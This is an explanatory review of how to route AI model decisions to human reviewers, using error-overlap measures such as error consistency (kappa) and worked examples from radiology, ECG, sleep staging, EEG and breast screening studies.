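# Routing cases to human review when people and models rely on different evidence

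## The routing problem

Routing is the choice of which decisions an AI model makes alone and which go to a person. The problem comes up wherever a model can process more cases than people have time to check, as in breast cancer screening, emergency radiology, and forensic comparison of face photographs. A good routing system sends people the cases they are likely to judge better than the model would, and it has to choose those cases before anyone knows the right answer.

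In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chest X-ray with an opacity, a pale patch in the lung that could be fluid, pus or blood. The most likely explanation is pus after pneumonia. But if the patient has had no persistent cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch could be blood. A radiologist can check the patient's notes for a cough. CheXpert, the AI model in their experiments, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image, so two patients with identical images and different histories would get identical scores.

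A case is an item that needs a decision (an X-ray, a heart recording, a pair of face photographs), and the reviewer is the person who receives it. A cue is a feature of the case, or a fact about it, that changes a person's or a model's answer. The patch can be a cue for both the radiologist and CheXpert, but the cough can be a cue only for the radiologist. The router is the rule or model that decides whether a case goes to a reviewer. It may be a simple threshold on the model's confidence or a second, separately trained model. The review budget is the share of cases that reviewers have time to examine.

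Sending every case to a reviewer would make the router unnecessary, but it would lose the time the model was meant to save, and expert time is expensive. Agarwal and colleagues paid teleradiology companies a piece rate of $7.50 to $13.00 for their radiologists' work. Reviewing a random sample costs less but finds little. Under RADPEER, a quality programme of the American College of Radiology, a second physician re-reads randomly selected examinations. According to *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, re-reading 5% of just five types of examination would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year. The two readings typically differ in fewer than 10% of examinations, and most of the differences are clinically insignificant.

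When the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, random selection can even increase errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer would be wrong on 150, and the budget allows review of 10% of cases. On a random 100 cases, the model makes about 10 errors and the reviewer about 15, so sending them to the reviewer adds about five errors. If the two err independently, the reviewer would be right on about 85 of the model's 100 errors. With the same model, reviewer and budget, a perfect router would send only those 85 cases and cut total errors from 100 to about 15.

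Real selection rules fall somewhere in between. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* describes a study at one NHS trust in which two lead radiologists re-examined only the scans where an AI system's findings conflicted with the original report. They confirmed a missed finding in 46% of the scans flagged for emphysema, 11.5% of those flagged for pulmonary embolism and 5.6% of those flagged for rib fractures. Missed findings were below 1% for every condition, so random re-reading would have found very few. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarises a simulation on more than 280,000 mammograms in which a second person read a mammogram only when the AI disagreed with the first reader. This removed up to 87% of second human readings while maintaining screening performance. Both designs need a human reading of every case before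 they can select any, and selection is harder when only the model has answered.

### Advice, fusion and deferral

A person can contribute to a model's decisions in several ways, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three basic workflows, which correspond to advice, fusion and deferral.

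With advice, the person sees the model's output and then decides. This is by far the most popular arrangement. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans during the rollout of an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positives at first and 12% by the second year. These rates do not measure whether the radiologists were right to agree. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues could measure that, using a panel of specialists as the standard. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their readings on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them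 as independent of their own impression, although both came largely from the same image.

Fusion combines the person's and the model's judgments by a rule, such as a vote or an average. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a project that found supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. In deferral, the system hands the case to the person, whose answer replaces the model's. In online content moderation, for example, a model often removes what is plainly prohibited and people judge the ambiguous posts.

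Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, put fusion and deferral into one formula. For each case *i*, the joint answer is

*joint answer* = *w*ᵢ × *person's answer* + (1 − *w*ᵢ) × *model's answer*

where the weight *w*ᵢ may change from case to case. In fusion it lies between 0 and 1. In deferral it is exactly 0 or exactly 1, which means that the system always discards one of the two judgments.

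That loss can matter, as a toy example in *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows. A model sees a summary of the patient's vital signs, an expert can find out the oral medical history, and the correct answer depends on both. The model alone can only guess between two possibilities, whereas a classifier that received both pieces of information would always be right. Deferral never combines them. Rastogi and colleagues found a related pattern in a simulation with ten features, some visible to both parties and the rest divided equally between them. The best joint answers tended to mix both judgments on each case when the parties shared few features, while picking one party per case was more often best when they shared most. Large differences in evidence may therefore be a reason for fusion rather than routing. The simulation used linear models and invented data, so it shows a tendency but doesn't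 measure how large the effect would be in a clinic.

Deferral is still the main subject here because it can save reviewers' time and because its success depends on choosing the right cases. Advice and fusion, which normally need a person on every case, serve as comparisons. The arrangements can overlap, since a reviewer who receives a deferred case with the model's score is also taking advice. Agarwal and colleagues treated this combination as a separate option when they worked out whether to use the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI's prediction for each case. Given how the radiologists actually used the predictions, most cases went to either the AI or the radiologist alone.

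### Why a person and a model make different errors

A common account of why people and AI systems make different errors is that they differ in information and capability. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) objects that this account is very general and does not distinguish between kinds of interaction. The account also has a gap that matters for routing, because some errors are noise and come from neither difference.

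With the cough, the person has a fact that never reaches the model. Such gaps can also exist within the imaging. *Navigating the Spectrum* points out that most tools for chest X-rays use only the frontal image, while radiologists also consider the side view. The benefit of the extra information varies considerably. Clinical history improved the readings of the 227 radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, but those readings were judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists who had seen the history themselves, which probably favours readers who have it too. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* tested three radiologists on CT scans from 84 patients and found that clinical information raised their accuracy in detecting primary tumours from 77% to 87%. *Radiology reporting* describes an older test with five radiologists and plain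 X-rays, which found a rise from 77% to only 80%.

A person and a model can also have the same information and use it differently. Pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, is often treated with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. To a radiologist, the drain means that somebody has already found the problem, but a model can learn to treat it as a sign of the disease. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) cites earlier work in which cases with a drain already in place accounted for part of the models' apparent skill. A model that relies on the drain would probably do worse on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

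Noise is variation in answers that is unrelated to the case. Rastogi and colleagues cite studies in medicine, clinical psychology and finance in which the same person sometimes answered the same problem differently the second time. Standard predictive models do not vary in this way, though a language model that samples its answers can. Noise may account for much of the difference between human and model errors that people attribute to complementary strengths. For example, the 2026 review of radiology describes human errors as often perceptual or due to fatigue or distraction, and AI errors as often due to poor generalisation or missing context. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule because of fatigue had the evidence and would have used it correctly on another day.

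Only differences in information and in how it is used concern evidence. If errors are random slips, a second reading by anyone equally competent will help, even if it is by the same person a week later. If a reader is wrong 10% of the time purely through independent slips, the majority of three such readings is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three readings without the patient's history can all fail in the same way on the patient who never had a cough, and thirty readings would be no better. So a reviewer may correct a model's errors without having drawn on different evidence. To show that the reviewer did, one would have to compare the reviewer with a second reading that had the same evidence as the first.

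Rastogi and colleagues also describe differences between the person's task and the model's. One tool that US hospitals used predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, which led to worse decisions for Black patients. When a person and a model predict different things, comparing their errors means little until someone decides which one should be predicted.

### From different cues to better routing

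Routing by evidence depends on four claims, each building on the one before: the person and the model rely on different cues; they therefore make errors on different cases; the person is the better judge on some of those cases; and a router can identify these cases in advance. Each claim can fail even if the earlier ones hold, so each needs its own evidence. The following sections test the claims one at a time, starting with errors because they are easier to observe than cues.

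People and models may differ less in the cues they use than it seems, because a model that receives only pixels can still pick up traces of a patient's history from them. To test for this, Wang and colleagues estimated each patient's risk of a disease from earlier hospital notes, then matched X-rays of patients with the disease to X-rays of patients without it who had nearly the same risk. The models did substantially worse on the matched images for every condition, so part of their skill may have come from inferring context that a clinician would already have. (Matching also removes many of the easy negatives, patients with little wrong with them, which could explain some of the drop.) Such overlap reduces what a person and a model can gain by working together. In the formal model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person and an AI can do better together than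 either alone (complementarity) only if the AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more their information overlaps, the narrower that interval becomes.

People and models that rely on different cues can still make the same errors. A doctor who relies on a fever and a model that relies on a shadow on an X-ray may both diagnose pneumonia, and both may be wrong. Whether they err on the same cases has to be measured, for instance with error consistency (κ), which adjusts how often they are both right or both wrong for the agreement expected by chance.

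Even when the reviewer and the model make different errors, deferring to the reviewer may not help. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer's 150 errors include all 100 of the model's. The model is then right in all 50 cases where only one of them is right, so no router could gain anything by deferring. Deferral can help only if there are cases like the psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg", in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) expresses part of this as a condition that the probability of the person being right and the AI wrong is greater than zero. One case in a million would meet that condition. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines a much more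 demanding condition for people who use a model's predictions. If the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, so that the two tend to err in opposite directions, the person can adopt strategies that guarantee an improvement in expected utility.

Finding the cases in advance is a separate difficulty. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* stresses that complementarity can only be established once the outcomes are known, but a router has to decide before then. It also has to decide with incomplete information about both parties. Nalisnick and colleagues observe that a delegation system with a full picture of how each team member behaves could make the predictions itself, and the team would be unnecessary. Sometimes the router has too little information to tell cases apart. If it receives only the image and CheXpert's score, it has no basis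 for treating the two patients with identical images differently, although one has a cough and the other doesn't, so it can only send both to the radiologist or neither.

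## Measuring whether people and models err on the same cases

Measuring error overlap requires a set of cases that both the person and the model have answered, and a reference label for each case, which is the answer counted as correct. Each case falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the model is right, only the person is right, or both are wrong. The counts form a two-by-two table.

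The number of joint errors is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how accurate the two parties are. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 90.5% of cases even if their errors are unrelated, as Athreya and Malladi point out in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026). Error consistency (κ) corrects for this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

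Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both parties are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates, which is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. A κ of 1 means the two are always right and wrong together, 0 means their errors are independent, and a negative value means they share fewer errors than chance would produce. Jacob Cohen devised the statistic in 1960 to measure agreement between raters. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to right and wrong answers in 2020, according to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of its weaknesses.

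### From κ to a ceiling

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model is right 90% of the time and the person 85%. Expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. If κ is 0, both are wrong on 15 cases. If κ is 0.4, observed agreement rises to 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.868, so exactly one of them is wrong on 132 cases. Together they make 250 errors, so the remaining 118 errors fall on cases where both are wrong. Each of those cases has two errors, so there are 59 of them.

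A perfect router picks the person or the model, whichever is right, so it fails only on cases where both are wrong. No system that defers to that person can be more accurate.

| κ | Both right | Only model right | Only person right | Both wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 (lowest possible) | 750 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 765 | 135 | 85 | 15 | 98.5% |
| 0.4 | 809 | 91 | 41 | 59 | 94.1% |
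| 0.77 (highest possible) | 850 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |

With these accuracies, each 0.1 increase in κ adds 11 joint errors and lowers the ceiling by 1.1 percentage points. At the highest possible κ, the ceiling equals the model's accuracy.

κ gives the ceiling but doesn't identify the cases to route. At κ = 0.4 there are 41 cases that the router should send to the person and 91 where the person would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The 41 might have something recognisable in common, such as poor image quality, or they might be scattered at random, and κ would be the same. If the router chooses at random, κ makes no difference at all: sending a random 100 cases to the person adds about five errors whatever its value.

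### Where κ misleads

The table shows one of the defects that Klein and colleagues describe. Even when the person misses everything the model misses, κ reaches only 0.77, because the person also makes 50 errors that the model does not. This maximum falls as the gap in accuracy widens. If the model were right on 99% of cases and the person still on 85%, κ could not exceed 0.11. A value of 0.11 suggests almost independent errors, which would be good for routing, but here it would mean that the person could not correct any of the model's mistakes.

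If one party is perfect and the other is not, κ is 0. For example, a model that is never wrong agrees with the person exactly when the person is right. Observed and expected agreement then both equal the person's accuracy, so the numerator of κ is zero. If both parties are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A κ of 0 can therefore describe a model with 85 correctable errors or a model with none, so reporting κ without the two accuracies leaves out what a router's designer most needs to know.

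Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive interpretation of κ, based on a hypothetical in which one party copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a certain fraction of cases and otherwise performs independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals that fraction. If their accuracies differ, κ is the fraction multiplied by a correction factor that depends on who copies whom. In the example with κ = 0.4, the model would have to copy about 35% of the person's results, or the person about 49% of the model's. A high κ does not show that the two used the same cues. The correction factor disappears if the party being copied is right on exactly half the cases. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using test sets on which people are right about half the time when comparing them with several models of different accuracy.

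Studies often left out the sampling error in κ. Klein and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the original size, keeping the two parties' results on each case together. They compute κ for the new set, repeat the procedure many times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this range was still about 0.2 wide at 400 cases. In the example of 1,000 cases, a difference of 0.2 in κ corresponds to 22 joint errors, or 2.2 percentage points of the ceiling, compared with a largest possible gain over the model alone of 4.1 points at κ = 0.4.

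Klein and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people on distorted photographs. They confirmed the main finding that people resemble each other in their errors more than models resemble people. But every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models could be chance. The researchers advise using at least 1,000 cases, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%, because above that there are too few errors to compare. Routine screening cases will rarely meet this accuracy condition. A hospital could add difficult cases to the test set, but the resulting ceiling would apply to that harder mixture, not to the hospital's usual patients.

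A single hospital deciding whether routing is worthwhile may not need κ. It can estimate the ceiling directly from the share of test cases on which at least one party was right. With 400 cases and a true ceiling of 94.1%, the 95% interval would run from roughly 92% to 96%. κ is more useful for comparing overlap between models or between tasks, if the accuracies are similar.

### Correlation and the accuracy gap

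Overlap and accuracy also interact when a system combines two judgments, and Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. Their demanding definition of complementarity requires a person and a model together to be more accurate than either two people together or two models together. The comparison with two people nearly controls for noise.

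In their model, each party has a hidden score for every possible answer, and the score of the right answer tends to stand out from the rest. Call the strength of this signal, relative to the noise, *h* for the person and *m* for the model, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores once the right answer is fixed. If the scores of both are equally variable, the strength of the combined signal is given by

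*combined strength*² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²)

Complementarity requires the combined strength squared of a person and a model to exceed that of two people and that of two models. For two people with the same strength and a correlation of ρ′, this value is 2*h*² / (1 + ρ′), and the same formula with *m* holds for two models. The condition is easier to meet when people resemble other people more closely, and models other models, and harder to meet when the gap in accuracy is large. With correlations close to the measured ones (0.33 between person and model, 0.62 between people, 0.71 between models), the formula implies that the model's signal must be at least about 79% as strong as the person's, and the person's at least about 72% as strong as the model's. Outside that range, adding a second judge of the better kind helps more than adding a judge of the other kind. Research on face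 comparison has a related condition, the proximal accuracy rule.

The correlations came from an experiment on 1,200 photographs of everyday objects and animals, each shown at four levels of visual noise. The 145 participants gave almost 29,000 answers, with a confidence rating for each, and five image classifiers from the 2010s labelled the same pictures. In the main analysis, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two classifiers. Pairs of one person and one classifier often did best, though not when the classifier was much weaker than the person, as AlexNet was. The classifiers are now outdated, but the condition doesn't depend on them.

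The effect of correlation on fused answers does not carry over directly to deferral. When the two parties differ greatly in strength, a higher correlation can improve a fused answer because the weaker party's score helps cancel noise in the stronger one's. Deferral has no such cancellation, and every additional joint error lowers the highest accuracy it can reach. The hidden correlation ρ also describes graded scores, while κ describes only right and wrong answers, so a ρ of 0.4 cannot be treated as a κ of 0.4.

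### Recent measurements

Better models do not necessarily make the same errors as people. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) collected 11,400 answers from 19 people who saw photographs under six artificial distortions, and tested 58 vision models on the same distortions. The best model was right on 67.5% of the images, the best person on 55.2% and the average person on 47.0%. κ between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in the paper's figure, but the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Because people were right about half the time, these values can serve as approximate copying probabilities.

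One of the distortions covered most of the picture with small patches from other photographs. The best person was right on 35.7% of these images and the best model on 53.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognised objects from the bits of background still visible between the patches. That would mean these models and people used different cues, but the experiment did not test which parts of the images the models used.

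*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) changed the visual information directly by blurring images before giving them to an existing, unmodified model. The model's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, so part of the difference in errors came from fine detail that the model used and people did not. However, the people in this benchmark had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, and human vision is less sensitive to fine detail in such brief glimpses. The same blur might make a model's errors less similar to those of a radiologist, who can zoom in and look again. Wolff and colleagues wanted a model that resembles people, but at a given accuracy, routing can help more when people do not share the model's errors.

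The mixture of easy and hard cases also affects κ. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 95% of the easy half of the cases and 55% of the hard half. Even if their errors are independent within each half, κ for the whole set is 0.21, because both do worse on the hard half. This pooled value still gives the correct ceiling for that mixture, but it would be misleading as evidence of shared cues. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, dealt with this by grouping distorted images by how much the distortion reduced human accuracy before comparing 31 models with people. On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks, an older type of vision model, made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. On very difficult images, the order reversed. Agreement between people remained higher than almost every model's agreement with people.

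Some newer models have closed that gap on at least one task. Athreya and Malladi compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes of objects and animals. The average κ between two people was 0.489, ranging from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, and 30 of those had a κ with people below 0.489. The other four, all commercial multimodal models, matched or exceeded that average. They were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest κ at 0.589. Claude Opus 4.7 had a κ of only 0.329, so the trend towards human-like errors was not steady. All these values are imprecise because the test used only 80 images, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human average.

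Athreya and Malladi also show that κ is a rescaled covariance between a model's success on an item and the share of people who get that item right, so it rises when the model fails more on the items that people find hard. The correlation between these two measures was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for SigLIP, an older vision model with a κ of 0.365. This kind of resemblance makes routing less useful. Based on the published accuracies and κ values, a perfect router with an average participant as reviewer could correct about 32% of SigLIP's errors but only about 22% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

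Outside object recognition, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents and people answered questions by searching 800 PDF documents. The best agents matched the people's accuracy but succeeded on largely different questions. Overlap in errors can thus vary widely even when accuracy is equal, and overlap measured on silhouettes or distorted photographs is a poor guide to overlap on mammograms.

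### Shared mistakes and different mistakes

κ treats all joint errors alike. If a person and a model both misidentify a bear, it makes no difference to κ whether both say "cat" or one says "cat" and the other "book". Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, introduced misclassification agreement to capture this. The calculation uses only the joint errors and applies Cohen's formula to the wrong answers themselves:

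misclassification agreement = (share of joint errors with the same wrong answer − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The share of matches expected by chance comes from how often each party gives each answer within the joint errors. Suppose the 59 joint errors in the example involve several possible diagnoses, the two parties give the same wrong diagnosis on 40 of them (68%), and 30% would match by chance. Misclassification agreement is then (0.68 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 0.54.

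Choosing between the two answers can't fix either kind of joint error. But if the person and the model give different wrong answers, the disagreement can flag the case for another person to review. This check would miss the 40 cases in which their wrong answers match. In the 2026 experiments by Xu and colleagues, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement on moderately difficult images, which suggests that some misleading features lead people and models to the same wrong answer. When images had very low contrast, people tended to fail on the same ones but gave different wrong answers.

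Misclassification agreement is of limited use in medicine and forensic work. When only two answers are possible, such as cancer or no cancer, a person and a model that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the measure adds no information. When more answers are possible, the measure uses only the cases that both get wrong, and these are very few. With the accuracies in the example and a κ of 0.4, a test set of 400 would contain only about 24 of them.

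### When experts supply the labels

All these measures assume that the reference labels are correct. In most of the image experiments, there is little doubt about the labels, even when participants fail to recognise the distorted picture, because each label comes from the original photograph. In medicine, there is often no undistorted original, and the label may be the opinion of other experts who looked at the same image.

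A wrong label can make a joint success look like a joint error. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* rechecked the questions that no tested model and no person had answered correctly. The recheck led to replacing fewer than 1% of items, mostly because of typing errors, and extending the accepted answers for fewer than 5%. If 20 of the 1,000 cases in the example had labels that wrongly counted both parties' correct answers as errors, the measured ceiling would be two percentage points too low. Checking only the joint errors leaves wrong labels in the other three groups uncorrected.

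Mistakes that the labelling experts share with the reviewer are more dangerous for routing. Suppose κ is 0.4, and the experts make the same mistake as the reviewer on 30 of the 91 cases where only the model is right. The reviewer is then scored as right on those 30 cases and the model as wrong. The reviewer's measured accuracy rises from 85% to 88%, the model's falls from 90% to 87%, and the number of cases that seem to need the reviewer grows from 41 to 71. A router that follows these labels perfectly would appear to reach 94.1% accuracy, but its true accuracy would be 91.1%. Almost three quarters of its apparent gain over the model's true accuracy would be false.

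κ would give no warning, because it would still be about 0.40. With two possible answers, both parties are right or both are wrong exactly when they give the same answer, so observed agreement does not depend on the labels at all. The labels affect κ only through the two accuracies. They do, however, determine which party gets the credit for each disagreement, and disagreements are the only cases on which routing can change the result.

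In the extreme case, the label is the human choice. In two of Athreya and Malladi's tasks, participants picked the odd one out of three colours or three objects, and their choice counted as correct. Accuracy is then the same as agreement with people, and a model cannot be counted as right where the human choice is wrong. A hospital that grades its model against its own radiologists' reports has much the same problem. It can measure how often the model and the radiologists disagree, but it needs evidence independent of both their opinions, such as a biopsy or the patient's later course, to find out who was right.

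## Error overlap in clinical signals and radiology

Many medical studies that compare a model with doctors publish only the accuracy of each, which is not enough to work out how much their errors overlap. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) reports that the AI system found 68.3% of 1,254 breast cancers and the first radiologist found 68.6%, when both cleared the same share of women without cancer. The number of cancers that only the radiologist found could be anywhere from about four, if the two missed almost exactly the same ones, to almost 400, if they never missed the same one. A router would gain almost nothing from that radiologist at the low end, but could find every cancer at the high end. A small study that counts who was right on which cases is therefore more useful for this question than a large one that gives only two accuracies.

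### Heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. Jin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiologist-level interpretable knowledge-fused deep neural network for automatic arrhythmia diagnosis*, tested a model and three cardiologists on 1,261 short ECGs, each recorded from a single lead. A recording could show a normal rhythm or one or more of five abnormal ones. An answer counted as right only if it named exactly the same rhythms as the reference label, which was the consensus of a committee. The counts cover every combination of right and wrong:

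| Cardiologists who were right | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 947 | 22 |
| Two | 97 | 19 |
| One | 33 | 17 |
| None | 105 | 21 |

The figure of 22 includes only the recordings that the model got wrong and all three cardiologists got right, so it understates how many model errors a cardiologist could have corrected. At least one cardiologist was right on 58 of the model's 79 errors. But a case normally goes to one reviewer, and on average a single cardiologist was right on about 40 of the 79 and wrong on about 159 recordings that the model got right. With that average cardiologist as reviewer, a perfect router would raise accuracy from the model's 93.7% to 96.9%, whereas sending every recording to the cardiologist would lower it to 84.3%.

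Because three people read every recording, the error overlap between two cardiologists can be compared with the overlap between a cardiologist and the model, a comparison most studies lack. An average cardiologist made about 198 errors. A second cardiologist was wrong on about 143 of those recordings, and the model on only about 39. Error consistency (κ) is roughly 0.67 between two cardiologists and 0.21 between a cardiologist and the model. If the cardiologists' errors had been independent, two of them would have shared only about 31. The cardiologists therefore mostly misread the same recordings, while the model tended to misread others, as one would expect if it used the recordings differently.

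The way the reference labels were set may partly explain why only the model was right on 105 recordings. The committee contradicted all three cardiologists on 126 recordings, a tenth of the total. Two of the cardiologists differed from each other on 1.6% of individual rhythm labels, but from the committee on 2.9% and 2.6%. Either the three cardiologists make the same mistakes, or the committee applied a rule that they did not. The model's design makes the second possibility plausible. After the neural network labels a recording, a separate step applies textbook criteria to correct its labels for rhythms that are unusually fast or slow but otherwise normal. Without this step, the model's accuracy on these recordings was 76.9%, about 17 percentage points lower. A program can apply a limit on heart rate exactly, while a person reading the trace may estimate the rate by eye. Some of the 105 recordings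 may therefore have been close to such a limit. In those cases, the model and the cardiologists would have used different cues, but the difference would be of little value to the patient.

Angiography, an X-ray examination using dye, is a better reference for blocked coronary arteries than a committee, because it lets doctors inspect the arteries directly. Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, used it as the reference for 33 ECGs that emergency doctors in Lausanne had found hard to interpret. Three cardiologists and a smartphone app, PMcardio, decided whether each ECG called for immediate angiography. Thirteen patients had an artery that was at least 90% blocked. The app recognised all 13, and the cardiologists recognised 8, 11 and 8.

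The app caught every blockage, including five, two and five that the first, second and third cardiologists respectively missed. Among the 20 patients without a blockage, the app raised eight false alarms and the cardiologists six, ten and nine, but the study doesn't report how many of these involved the same patients. The first cardiologist could therefore have been right where the app was wrong on anywhere from two to eight patients. Always choosing the correct answer when he and the app disagreed would have given the right result for at least 27 patients and possibly all 33, compared with 25 for the app alone.

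There were only 13 blockages, so the 95% interval for the app's detection rate runs from 75% to 100%. The sample excluded critically ill patients, and the cardiologists were not given the information about symptoms that they would normally have. Angiography is also an imperfect reference. Zimmerli and colleagues note that medication can reopen an artery before the examination, so some of the false alarms may have been correct when the ECG was recorded.

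### Sleep and brain recordings

Sleep staging has no reference test comparable to angiography, so the only way to check a scorer's labels is to compare them with another scorer's. A trained scorer divides a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into about 1,000 stretches of 30 seconds and assigns each to one of five stages: wakefulness, three depths of non-REM sleep, or REM sleep, in which most vivid dreams occur.

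In *Fully-automated sleep staging*, Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing neural network, U-Sleep, to people with Parkinson's disease or a sleep disorder that often precedes it. They then asked a second scorer, who saw neither the model's answers nor the first scorer's, to rescore 31 nights. In this study, κ measures agreement on sleep stages, not on which answers were right. It averaged 0.59 between the first scorer and the model, 0.54 between the two scorers, and 0.58 between the second scorer and the model. A scorer and the model therefore disagreed about as often as two scorers did.

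The researchers picked 21 of the 31 nights because the first scorer and the model agreed poorly on them. On those nights, the first scorer disagreed with the model on the stage of 33% of the stretches and with the second scorer on 34%. This selection should have made the model look worse than the second scorer, because unusually low agreement is partly due to chance and tends to rise when someone new scores the same night, yet the second scorer did no better. On the other ten nights, which the researchers chose from those with better agreement, the first scorer agreed more with the model (κ of 0.75) than with the second scorer (0.64). There the selection favoured the model, and so did training it partly on data from the first scorer.

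These disagreements cannot be divided into cases where only the person was right and cases where only the model was, so a router that sent them to a scorer would often replace one debatable answer with another. The model's average confidence can still identify the difficult nights. It was the only independent predictor of agreement with the scorer among the factors known before a person had scored the night, including the patient's age. Each additional percentage point of confidence was associated with a κ about 0.011 higher. Strøm and colleagues also used confidence to set uncertain stretches aside. When they kept only the REM stretches with confidence of at least 0.8, the scorer agreed with about 96% of them, compared with 85% before. This excluded about a third of REM sleep, but 323 of 339 people still had at least five minutes of it, enough to measure muscle activity as the diagnosis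 requires. When a decision needs only a sample of clear cases, leaving out the unclear ones can work better than sending them to a reviewer.

A study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp, comes closer to counting cases but has internal problems. Blinks, heartbeats and muscle tension contaminate these recordings, so software splits them into components, and a technician decides which reflect the brain. *AutocleanEEG* (ElSayed, Westerkamp and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels with those of ICLabel, an older classifier, and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model that saw the same plots as the technician. The two models agreed with each other but not with the human on 18.9% of components. If the human labels are right, two quite different models share many errors, so agreement between models would be a poor reason to skip review. But the human labels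 are also the reference, so these could equally be human errors. The study also reports that all three sources agreed on 67.6% of components but that GPT-4.1 matched the human on only 59%, which is impossible if both figures cover the same components.

### Which breast cancers readers and models miss

Breast screening has a stronger reference standard. If a radiologist recalls a woman for further tests, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. If nobody recalls her, a cancer registry can show whether doctors diagnosed cancer later. Interval cancers are those that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round. Only some of them were visible on the earlier mammogram.

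*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (2024) covers 143 cancers that a national registry recorded within 12 months of a screening examination. Radiologists and an AI system both detected 79 of them, only the radiologists detected 21, only the AI detected 17, and both missed 26. The totals were nearly equal, at 100 for the radiologists and 96 for the AI. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) covers a harder group, 454 cancers in the second breast of women who had already had cancer in the first. Radiologists and an AI system both detected 205 of these on the mammogram, only the radiologists detected 38, only the AI detected 66, and both missed 145. The study comes from South Korea, where these women commonly have an ultrasound scan with their mammogram. Ultrasound and other examinations revealed the cancers that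 the radiologists had missed on the mammogram.

In both studies each party found cancers that the other missed, so it matters for routing whether those cancers share recognisable features. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, asked 14 radiologists to describe 26 cancers on which an AI system and earlier readers had disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the 15 cancers the AI had missed and 21 mm for the 11 a reader had missed. The radiologists saw no lesion in 29% of their assessments of the cancers the AI had missed, compared with 16% for those a reader had missed. They described calcifications, small deposits of calcium, as the main finding more often in the cancers a reader had missed (27% against 18%), although that difference could easily be chance.

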